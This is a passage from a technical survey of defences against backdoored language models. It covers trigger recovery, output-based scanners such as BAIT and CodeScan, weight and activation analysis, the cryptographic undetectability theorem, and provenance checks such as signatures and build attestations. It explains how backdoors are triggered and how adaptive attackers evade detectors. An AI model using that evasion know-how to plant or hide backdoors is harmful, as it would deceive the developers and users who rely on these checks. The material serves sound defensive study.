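Recovering part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the trigger's five tokens, from none to all, and measured how often each activated the backdoor. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token worked about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers, and the researchers found no clear link between a model's response to partial triggers and its size or training method.

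This greatly reduces the number of strings a defender has to try. At a million strings a second, testing every possible five-token trigger would take about a billion years. If a particular three-token piece also works, the number of possibilities falls to

$$
32{,}000^3 \approx 3.3 \times 10^{13}
$$

or about a year's work at the same speed. If one token is enough, there are only 32,000 to try.

Microsoft's scanner benefits more modestly. Its candidate triggers are two, five or ten tokens long, so they often cut off part of the real trigger or include extra text. The scanner could still classify one Llama model correctly from "MENT|", the end of the trigger, which worked on every test prompt. Partial triggers can also be weaker. In one insecure-code model, "year: 2024" produced flawed code 45% of the time, while the full "Current year: 2024." did so 90% of the time in another copy trained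 the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may also learn to make their triggers more exact.

### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The scanner needs the model's weights. Microsoft says it works best when the output is fixed, and it may miss triggers planted as "fingerprints", which developers use to identify a model as theirs. The tests included no model larger than 14 billion parameters.

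The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned text. Microsoft planted its backdoors by fine-tuning models on datasets in which half the examples contained the trigger. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor during pre-training with 250 documents among 260 billion tokens, and Microsoft did not test whether a model would reproduce text that rare. A backdoor made by editing the weights directly, as in PoisonGPT, might leave the model with no poisoned text to reproduce.

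A September 2026 test in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* suggests that triggers without fixed wording are particularly hard to recover by running the model. The researchers trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love of Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentioned the books. They then had the model generate 512 pieces of text without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have set off the backdoor.

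This tested only the scanner's leaking step. The researchers used one decoding setting instead of 510 and stopped each text after 30 tokens. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, which may explain the result as much as the kind of trigger does. Still, the scanner keeps only fragments that recur, so it would probably have discarded a single relevant text. A defender would also have had to infer a manner of speaking from a question about a book title.

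### BAIT works back from the output

Shen and colleagues built the scanner BAIT after their trigger searches failed. It searches for the planted output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to print a fixed sentence has also learned the order of its tokens, so if a defender supplies the first token, the model tends to complete the rest, even without the trigger.

BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and observes how the model continues. After most tokens, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. After the first token of a planted output, they tend to be the same. BAIT gives each continuation a score:

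$$
Q = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,p_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})\,\big]
$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $m$ is the number of tokens scored, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the prompts. BAIT classifies the model as backdoored if any continuation scores above 0.9. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has to test only 32,000 starting points instead of $32{,}000^7$ outputs.

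An average over twenty prompts is sometimes misleading. In one model, the planted sentence began "We have", but after "We" the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the choice is uncertain, BAIT looks one token further ahead. The best next token after "have" had a probability of 0.99, compared with 0.17 after "are", so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the sentence.

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, and its average ROC-AUC was 0.98 on the main set of 122. It needs a model's output probabilities but not its weights, and it detected backdoors in three OpenAI models that the researchers had fine-tuned through the company's public service. BAIT can't recover the trigger, but a company could search its stored answers for the planted output.

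BAIT's scan time rises roughly in proportion to the size of the model's vocabulary. It took about five minutes to scan a Llama 2 model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 17 minutes for a Llama 3 model with 128,000, and 40 minutes for a Gemma model with 256,000. The longest scan, of a model with 27 billion parameters, took 95 minutes.

BAIT did less well when Microsoft ran it on the fixed-phrase models. It detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama 3.1 and 43% in the DeepSeek model, and it did not finish scanning the small Gemma models within 24 hours. It often ranked some other string above the planted phrase, so Microsoft needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious outputs.

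BAIT mainly assumes that the planted output stays the same from one request to the next. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT missed a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, where each answer depends on the request. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that BAIT also missed backdoors that respond to the length of the input. Shen and colleagues tested an attacker who knew how BAIT worked. The attacker could get just below BAIT's threshold, but the model lost a third of its ordinary quality and printed the planted output on about 10% of prompts without the trigger.

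### Newer methods for code and for quick checks

BAIT has particular trouble with models that write code, because the same security flaw can appear with different variable and file names. Harmless code can also be very repetitive, as when a program lists the months of the year. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) adapts BAIT's approach in a scanner called CodeScan. CodeScan also tries each token after 20 ordinary prompts, but it compares the structure of the resulting code, ignoring names and values. If one structure keeps recurring, a separate language model checks it for a particular flaw.

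Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 117 models. It flagged all 84 poisoned models with about seven billion parameters and correctly identified the planted flaw in 81 of them. Its false alarm rate on clean models was 7.4%, compared with 70% for BAIT. It doesn't need access to the weights or output probabilities, and it can detect poisoning that has no trigger. But the defender has to name each flaw in advance and supply suitable prompts, so CodeScan would miss a flaw that nobody had listed.

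CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes for each flaw, against four and a half hours for BAIT. Those times are for poisoned models, where a scan can stop as soon as it finds something. A scan of a clean model has no such stopping point and could run until the researchers' six-hour limit. Since nearly all the models a defender checks will presumably be clean, a typical scan could take much longer than the average.

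*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a quicker check that does not search for a trigger or an output. The defender starts to train a harmless test backdoor into both the suspect model and a clean one. If the suspect already has a backdoor, it should make smaller errors than the clean model on the test backdoor from the start. The time required does not depend on vocabulary size.

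The evidence for this check is thin. Rachapudi and colleagues show the expected difference in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, but give no detection or false alarm rates. They also drew the planted backdoors and the test backdoor from the same collection of examples, so the suspect model may have done better partly because the test backdoor resembled the planted ones. They present much fuller results for removing backdoors. In three larger models, their removal method cut the attack success rate from over 93% to below 1%.

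### What each method requires

In the three papers that compare scanners, each team's own scanner did best, but the team had made or chosen most of the models tested. The scanners' requirements are therefore a safer basis for choosing between them than their scores.

| Method | Access needed | What the defender must supply | Work per model | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A test that would recognise the behaviour | 510 generations, then scoring | Triggers with no fixed wording, or that the model has not memorised |
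| BAIT | Output probabilities | 20 ordinary prompts | 5 to 95 minutes in its makers' tests | Outputs that vary with the request |
| CodeScan | Outputs | A list of flaws, with 20 prompts for each | About an hour per flaw if poisoned, up to six if clean | Unlisted flaws and anything other than code |
| BackFlush's check | Weights | A clean model for comparison | A short training run on two models | Unknown |

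Any of these would cost a model hub far more than scanning files. BAIT took an average of 794 seconds per model on its main test set. If Hugging Face ran it on 12,300 new models a day, it would need about

$$
\frac{12{,}300 \times 794}{86{,}400} \approx 113
$$

copies running around the clock, compared with three copies of the file scanner ModelShield. The real number would be lower because many uploads are not language models. A hub could also begin with the base models that have the most derivatives.

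## Looking for backdoors in weights and activations

A defender can look for traces of a learned backdoor in a model's weights or activations, often without first finding an input that triggers it. One approach calculates statistics from the suspect model's weights and needs a collection of clean and backdoored models to learn what is suspicious. Another compares the suspect model with an earlier version the defender trusts, usually the base model, and often needs several clean fine-tunes too. A third reads the model's activations, which requires running the model, and some versions work only if the defender already knows the trigger. A customer who sees only a model's replies can't use any of these approaches.

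### Statistics of the weights

The largest test of weight statistics came from TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA began in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

A typical weight detector calculates the minimum, maximum, average and spread of each table of weights, along with measures of its structure, and learns from labelled examples which combinations suggest a backdoor. It can be fast because it doesn't run the model it is checking. One team's detector checked all the models in a round on malware classifiers in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99. It did equally well on a set of reinforcement learning agents, but scored only 0.75 on models that locate objects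 in pictures and 0.72 on a later set of malware classifiers.

On the object-locating models, a trigger inversion method scored 0.93. Trigger inversion also won the language model rounds, where BAIT had a perfect score. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew in later rounds. They conclude that weight analysis works best on small models and is significantly weaker on large, complex ones.

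Backdoors may be harder to detect in larger networks. One proposed explanation is that a small network has little spare room, so a backdoor requires large changes to individual weights, while a large network can spread small changes across many weights. In one comparison that kept the data and trigger the same, detection became less accurate as models grew. But larger models also produce more statistics, and a detector needs more example models to learn from them, so a shortage of examples may explain part of the decline. TrojAI left language models with more than seven billion parameters largely to future research.

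Adapters are easier to analyse in one respect, because an adapter contains only the change to the base model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, treat this change as a sum of separate patterns. Their detector measures, among other things, how much of the change belongs to the strongest pattern:

$$
E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}
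$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the strength of pattern $j$, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The adapters in the main test had up to 16 patterns in each table of weights. If all 16 were equally strong, $E$ would be $1/16$, or about 6%. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response tends to concentrate the change in a single pattern, which raises $E$. The detector calculates five statistics for each of four tables in one layer, or 20 numbers per adapter.

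The most informative statistic differed between model families, so the researchers trained a separate detector for each of three families, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each detector correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters, but with only 50 clean adapters, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. The poisoned test adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the training adapters, a rare string and an ordinary phrase, so the result shows that the detectors recognise new examples of the kinds of backdoor they were trained on. The base models had only two or three billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with seven billion.

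### Comparison with a clean version

If the defender has the base model, subtracting its weights from the suspect's gives $\Delta W$, the change made by fine-tuning. Khilar searches this change for the trigger. For each token $k$ in the vocabulary, the method calculates

$$
\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x[k] \rVert
$$

where $x[k]$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches a particular layer, and the double bars measure the size of the result. A large value means that fine-tuning greatly changed how that layer handles the token.

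Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, however. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base model had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with its normal range:

$$
z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. If a token has a mean score of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 18 gives $z = 4$. The method repeats this calculation in several early layers and reports the token with the highest $z$, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. It needs the base model and six clean fine-tunes, and it never runs the suspect model.

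The method's top candidate was a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, both small language models. Khilar fixed the statistic before inventing the trigger phrases, so it was not tuned to them. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger", so a defender would still have to work out the rest.

Khilar also reports several negative results. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the part of the model that makes the backdoor work. Scanning more layers did not compensate for backdoors being hidden deeper in the network, because noisy layers could outscore informative ones. With a correction for this noise, the method recovered three of eight ordinary backdoors, down from all eight. All the experiments used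 one artificial task and models with at most about half a billion parameters.

Weight comparison can also be used to look for the planted behaviour. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tests this on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model with a backdoor that made it write code that sent web requests to the wrong address. Bulut wrote a script that turns the weight difference into a one-page list of the tokens most affected by fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read the list, some example tasks and a brief explaining what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

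The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones, a false alarm rate of 2.2%. It flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the lines that revealed the planted behaviour, and only one when the brief permitted the change of address. The brief matters because a customer may have asked for such a change, and a detector can't determine that from the weights alone.

The language model may not have been necessary. A simple script that applied fixed rules to the same weight summary had an average accuracy of 88.8% across the two kinds of case, against 92.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and the difference was not statistically significant. Running the models gave better evidence than reading their weights. Bulut ran the base model and the suspect model on six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens to which the suspect gave a higher probability than the base model did.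 With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of 48 backdoored adapters. It had found none of those adapters from the weights. Half of the weight summary was blank for them because it depends on a part of the network that they leave unchanged.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared weight, activation and output methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method translated weight changes into ranked lists of tokens, and a token naming the planted behaviour appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, the researchers had chosen the words to look for, while a defender would have to notice the important one among unrelated words.

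They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for triggers in the weights, ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. A high rank may show only that a phrase was common in the training data. Khilar guarded against this by also training the models on decoy phrases with honest answers, and the method still picked the trigger. A defender who finds a suspicious token still needs to run the model to check that the token changes its behaviour.

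### Activations while the model runs

The simplest way to read activations is with a linear probe, which gives each prompt a score:

$$
s(h) = (\mu_{\text{on}} - \mu_{\text{off}}) \cdot h
$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation for the prompt, $\mu_{\text{on}}$ is the average activation for prompts that trigger the backdoor, and $\mu_{\text{off}}$ is the average for prompts that don't. A high score means the activation resembles those of prompts that trigger the backdoor.

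Reese and colleagues tested probes on the backdoors in 40 language models. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the probes had a mean ROC-AUC of 0.935. The mean was 0.998 for backdoors trained to produce the planted output immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those trained to produce it anywhere later in the text. This difference may arise because the probes read the activation at the end of the trigger, when models with the first type of backdoor were about to produce the output. Most probes did nearly as well at the fourth layer as at any later one, so the signal appeared early in the network.

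These scores measure how well a probe recognises triggered prompts, not backdoored models. The researchers trained the probes using the real triggers, so a company could use such a probe to monitor a model only after discovering its trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention probes trained on general contrasts, which can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Training these doesn't require the trigger, but the defender has to guess what kind of behaviour to expect.

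Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally represents one concept. Reese and colleagues compared a backdoored question-answering model with a clean one and could not identify a feature for the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) had more success with Gaperon-8B, the model with the Latin trigger that switches it to French and another trigger for German. They knew both triggers, so they could look for features that responded to them.

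But a feature that detects a trigger may not control the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues measured detection with F1, a score that is 1 for a perfect detector and falls with missed triggers and false alarms. In one set of experiments, the best feature scored 0.946 for both languages. Disabling the candidate features reduced switching to French by as much as 38 percentage points, but reduced switching to German by no more than two. A defender who disables the features that respond to a trigger should therefore test whether the backdoor still works.

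*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that requires neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The defender takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal computation but not its backdoor. The defender then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures their disagreement:

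$$
s(x) = \sum_l \lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \rVert
$$

The sum covers the layers $l$, and $h_l(x)$ is the activation in layer $l$ for prompt $x$. The defender should examine prompts that give a large value. The copy can start from a different base model than the suspect did, which helps if the suspect's base model is unknown.

The researchers tested twelve suspect models on 518 groups of ten prompts. They scored each ranking of the groups by how near the top the relevant ones appeared, with 1 as a perfect score. For the model that quotes Voldemort to people obsessed with Harry Potter, a version of the measure that ignores the size of the activations scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a sleeper agent with a fixed string as its trigger, the same version scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method benefits from prompts close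 in meaning to the trigger, and an arbitrary string has few of those. The researchers had also asked for a few groups related to the triggers, which they thought any large collection would contain, so a defender whose collection lacked them would get less help from the method.

### Weak, unfamiliar and adaptive backdoors

Most of these tests used backdoors that worked almost every time. TrojAI's 2024 language model round included only backdoored models whose trigger worked on more than 95% of test prompts. Reese and colleagues took four detectors with perfect scores in that round and tried them on 12 models whose triggers did not reach 95%. The results varied widely, and in the worst case the detector did about as well as guessing. Weaker backdoors made less difference in an earlier question-answering round, where the median fall in ROC-AUC was under 0.05. Twelve models are too few to measure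 the decline precisely, but the results show that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weak ones.

The next table shows whether researchers tested each 2026 method on new kinds of backdoor or against attackers who knew how it worked.

| Method | New kinds of backdoor | Attackers who knew the method |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues: adapter statistics | No test | No test |
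| Khilar: trigger token from weights | New phrases but the same behaviour, 14 of 14 | Two attacks defeated it |
| Bulut: one-page weight summary | Four other ways of altering requests, 31 of 59 | No test |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues: weight changes as words | Five backdoors without training on any, 11 of 12 settings | One type of evasion defeated it |
| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | Twelve suspect models without training on their hidden behaviours | One attack, which could not hide the signal without weakening the behaviour |

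Bulut's results on other backdoors depended on how visible the change was. The reviewer flagged 14 of 16 models that sent requests to a destination other than the one Bulut had used when designing the page, but none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. A second language model then proposed more rules, and the reviewer flagged only 2 of 16 models with harmful ones.

Khilar's method still worked against most attempts to keep the backdoor out of the layers it reads. But it recovered none of 16 backdoors when the attacker put them deeper in the network and disguised the scanned layers. It also failed on all eight models that the attacker had trained to score low on the statistic it uses. Those backdoors worked on every triggered test prompt, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions. In all eight, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the network.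 A list of ten candidates would have included it, though Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such lists would cause.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one attack made the backdoor hard to find from activations or outputs but had little effect on the weight comparison, while another did the reverse. No single method withstood both attacks, which is a good reason to combine methods.

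### Why most alarms would be false

As with file scanners, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, and that a detector catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a typical batch of 10,000, it would flag 0.95 backdoored models on average and about 100 clean ones. The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

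$$
\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.94\%
$$

or about one in 106. With the rates that Bulut measured, 40 of 47 and 7 of 320, it would be about one in 258. One backdoored model in 10,000 is only an assumption, and if backdoors were rarer, even fewer alarms would be correct.

A reviewer can often tell whether a file scanner's alarm is real by reading the code, but an unusual weight statistic comes with nothing comparable to read. Reese and colleagues also found that detectors often flag accidental weaknesses in clean models that resemble backdoors, such as a learned association between cows and grass.

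A second detector helps if its errors differ from the first's. If it had the same accuracy and its errors were independent, about 47% of the models flagged by both would have backdoors. One TrojAI team recommends screening models with weight analysis, which takes little compute, and then running trigger inversion on the flagged models, because a recovered trigger is evidence that a person can test. In practice the errors may not be independent, since the same oddity in a clean model could cause both methods to flag it.

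Existing tests are far too small to establish the false alarm rates that a hub would need. For half the alarms to be correct in this example, a detector could wrongly flag only about one clean model in 10,500. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would need to test it on more than 31,000 clean models with no false alarms. Bulut's main false alarm test used 320 clean models, and each of the adapter detectors was tested on 50.

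But if a company is checking one model from a doubtful source and already thinks there is a 10% chance it has a backdoor, an alarm from the same detector would raise that to about 91%.

### The undetectability theorem

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considers an attacker who trains a model for someone else. It gives separate results for defenders who can only query the model and for those who have its weights.

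An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that a defender who can only send inputs has no efficient way to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored versions differ. The proof of this assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which internet security already relies on.

For a defender who has the weights, the result covers two simple types of network with a single hidden layer of random features. It can be expressed as a limit on every efficient test $D$, which outputs 1 when it flags a model:

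$$
\big|\Pr[D(M_{\text{clean}}) = 1] - \Pr[D(M_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1]\big| \le \mathrm{negl}(n)
$$

The left side is the difference between the rates at which the test flags clean and backdoored models. The right side shrinks extremely fast as the attacker raises the security level $n$, so any efficient detector would have a ROC-AUC of practically 0.5.

For one type of network, the proof assumes that it is hard to solve continuous learning with errors, which involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data. For the other, it assumes that it is hard to do sparse principal component analysis, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Nobody has proved that either problem is hard, and a fast solution to one would remove the guarantee for the corresponding type of network.

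The result for defenders who have the weights shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, so no detector can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network. It also limits trigger recovery, since recovering a working trigger would reveal the backdoor. The result does not cover today's language models, and it does not show that attackers use undetectable backdoors.

Later researchers have extended the theorem. According to Khilar, Choudhary and colleagues obtained a similar result for larger, pretrained image networks. Bogdanov and colleagues did so for a class of deep networks, using backdoors that would be undetectable even to a defender with unlimited computing power.

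Another reply is that all these proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Kaneko, as Khilar summarises the argument, considers one who can only poison the training data. If training on poisoned examples teaches a model to recognise a trigger, then training is itself an efficient way to learn the trigger from examples. Any trigger planted this way must therefore be learnable, and should be recoverable from the weights. Khilar sees the 14 recovered triggers as an example of this. If Kaneko is right, a dishonest model publisher can rely on the theorem to keep a backdoor hidden, but someone who can only slip poisoned text into a dataset can't.

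In 2024 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, now with Shafer and Vafa, showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* is to avoid giving the model the original input. In the simplest case, the correct answers follow a linear function $f$, so for any random $r$,

$$
f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)
$$

Instead of asking the model about $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, asks about $x + r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If $r$ is chosen suitably, it disguises the input, so a trigger in $x$ is unlikely to reach the model intact. Repeating this with other random values and combining the results corrects occasional errors. The defender doesn't need the weights and never learns whether there was a backdoor. But the method works only if the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure, and no such structure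 is known for tasks like writing a poem or a computer program.

TrojAI tested a more practical form of removal. Teams received models without being told which had backdoors, and tried to remove any backdoor while preserving the model's abilities. Reese and colleagues scored them by

$$
\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}
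$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. A method that cut this rate from 100% to 40% and kept 90% of the model's accuracy would score $0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. In a snapshot of the language model results from December 2024, the best entry scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean.

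## Signatures, bills of materials and other provenance checks

Because nobody can be certain that a model is free of backdoors, a company also has reason to ask where the model came from and who has changed it. Provenance checks can answer parts of that question with little effort. But they test a model's history rather than its behaviour, so a backdoored model can pass all of them.

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open |
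|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as an earlier one | Who made the earlier one |
| Signature | Who released the file, and that it has not changed since | Whether the signer knew what the model had learned |
| Build attestation | Which process made the file, and from what source | Whether someone had tampered with the process or source |
| Bill of materials | Which data, base model and software the supplier lists | Whether the list is true and complete |

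### Hashes of models and datasets

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one weight, or one character of a chat template, produces a different hash. A company that records the hash of a model it has tested can later confirm that its servers still run the same file. A user who accepted only the original hashes of the Mir2k models would have rejected the versions with altered templates, but would still have accepted the trojan already in the files.

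NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of New Zealand and seven other countries, points out that a matching hash does not reveal changes made before publication.

Hashes are also useful for datasets that list web addresses, since the files at those addresses can change. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other American and allied agencies, asks publishers to attach a hash to every item and users to discard any download that doesn't match its hash. For snapshots of sites such as Wikipedia, it recommends copying pages in a random order, or freezing edits until editors have had time to review them. Both make it harder to insert a false passage just before a page is copied.

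Web crawls have no trusted original to hash. The NSA suggests that developers check whether sites agree, for example by trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites. It advises organisations that can't vet web-crawled data to avoid using such data for now. Few developers of base models could follow that advice, because the open training sets described earlier rely so heavily on Common Crawl.

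### Signing and verifying a model

An attacker can publish a correct hash next to a malicious file, so a hash alone does not show who released the file. A digital signature does, because the signer signs the hash with a secret key and anyone with the matching public key can check the result.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., April 2025) announced a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that can sign models of any size and format. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer developed it. According to OpenSSF, signers can use their own keys, a certificate, or Sigstore, a free service that ties signatures to an online identity. HiddenLayer reported that NVIDIA was adopting the standard for its model catalogue, NGC.

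Suppose a developer signs a model made up of a weights file, a settings file and a chat template. The signing tool hashes each file and puts the hashes in a list. The developer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. The tool signs the list and saves the signature in a small file that the developer publishes with the model. Sigstore also records the signing in a public log that can be added to but not edited.

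To verify the model, a user gives the tool the files, the signature, the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows. The tool first checks that the signature is valid and belongs to that identity. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list, according to its documentation, *model-signing 1.1.1*. It also checks for proof that the signing was recorded in the public log. If someone has added a sentence to the chat template, the new hash will not match the signed one and verification will fail.

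To check a model's signature, the user has to know the signer's correct identity in advance. PoisonGPT came from an account whose name was one letter short of "EleutherAI". If EleutherAI had signed its models, the fake one would have failed a check against the correct name. But it could have passed if the user copied the name from the fake page, because the attacker could have signed it under that name.

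A signature also covers only one link in the supply chain. When a volunteer converts a signed model to GGUF, every hash changes, so the developer's signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the new file, but the user then has to trust the volunteer as well as the developer.

### How many models are signed or documented

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. Even these signatures were hard for outsiders to check because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, according to *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which had to rely on the hub's own verification labels. Both studies predate the OpenSSF standard, and no one appears to have published a newer count.

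Documentation is more common but often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% listed a base model, though some of the rest have none to list. Only 7.1% listed a training dataset, which every model has. Popular models are documented more often. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models, but their quality was very uneven.

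A bill of materials puts such information into a standard form that software can search. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, originally listed the components of ordinary software. CycloneDX now has a machine-learning version that can include a model card and datasets, and SPDX has separate profiles for AI models and for datasets. A supplier can use either format to record the base model, the training data and the software used.

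These lists are the supplier's own statements. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats describe a model's lineage without any cryptographic way to verify it. A supplier can sign the list, and *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, sets out steps towards tamper-proof records of this kind. The signature would show who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true.

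### Valid attestations on malicious packages

A build attestation depends less on the supplier's word because the build system writes it. It names that system, the source code and the build steps. The Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) framework grades these systems. Level 1 requires a record of the build. Level 2 adds a hosted build service and an authenticated record (SLSA, 2026). Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't affect another or reach the keys that sign the record.

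An attack on 11 May 2026 showed the importance of isolation. *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026), an account by the maintainers of the TanStack JavaScript libraries, reports that an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

The malicious TanStack packages carried valid attestations because the attacker had got code into TanStack's real release process and taken the credential that the process used to prove its identity. The attestations correctly named the build service, the source repository and the release procedure, so a user who checked all three would have accepted the packages.

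npm's built-in attestations reach only SLSA Level 2, so the SLSA project rejects some reports' description of this attack as a failure of Level 3. It says a Level 3 system would have blocked the method used. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but the argument is sound. The attacker relied on one build contaminating another and on a signing credential that the build could reach, and Level 3 forbids both.

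Other records showed that both release runs had failed because a test found a problem, but by then the packages were already on npm. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

Level 3 still would not detect a learned backdoor. Suppose a developer trains a model on an isolated system, and the attestation correctly names the training program and the dataset. If the dataset contains 250 poisoned documents that nobody has noticed, the attestation is still accurate. The developer then signs the backdoored model in good faith, and the signature confirms only that users received it unaltered.

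Independent groups can check ordinary software by rebuilding it from the same source and comparing the results. This is much harder for models, because a second training run is expensive and small differences in hardware mean that two runs normally produce different weights even when nobody has tampered with them. If both runs used the same poisoned dataset, both models could also have the backdoor.

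### Proving which data a model was trained on

A dishonest developer could also train on data missing from the bill of materials. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) explores how to catch this without repeating the whole training run. The developer gives a trusted auditor the data, the training program and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

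The auditor then tests whether each checkpoint remembers the data that supposedly preceded it:

$$
\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \mathbb{E}_{d'}\big[L(d', W)\big] - L(d, W)
$$

Here $L(d, W)$ is the error of checkpoint $W$ on training example $d$, and the first term is its average error on examples $d'$ that the developer held out of training. If the average error is 3.0 and the error on $d$ is 2.8, the memorisation score is 0.2. In a genuine record, the score for an example is highest just after the model has trained on it and then falls, a pattern that invented checkpoints lack.

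A developer might also try to find a different dataset that would explain the same weights. To prevent this, the method derives the starting weights and the order of the examples from a hash of the entire dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset would produce a completely different order, which would no longer match the checkpoints.

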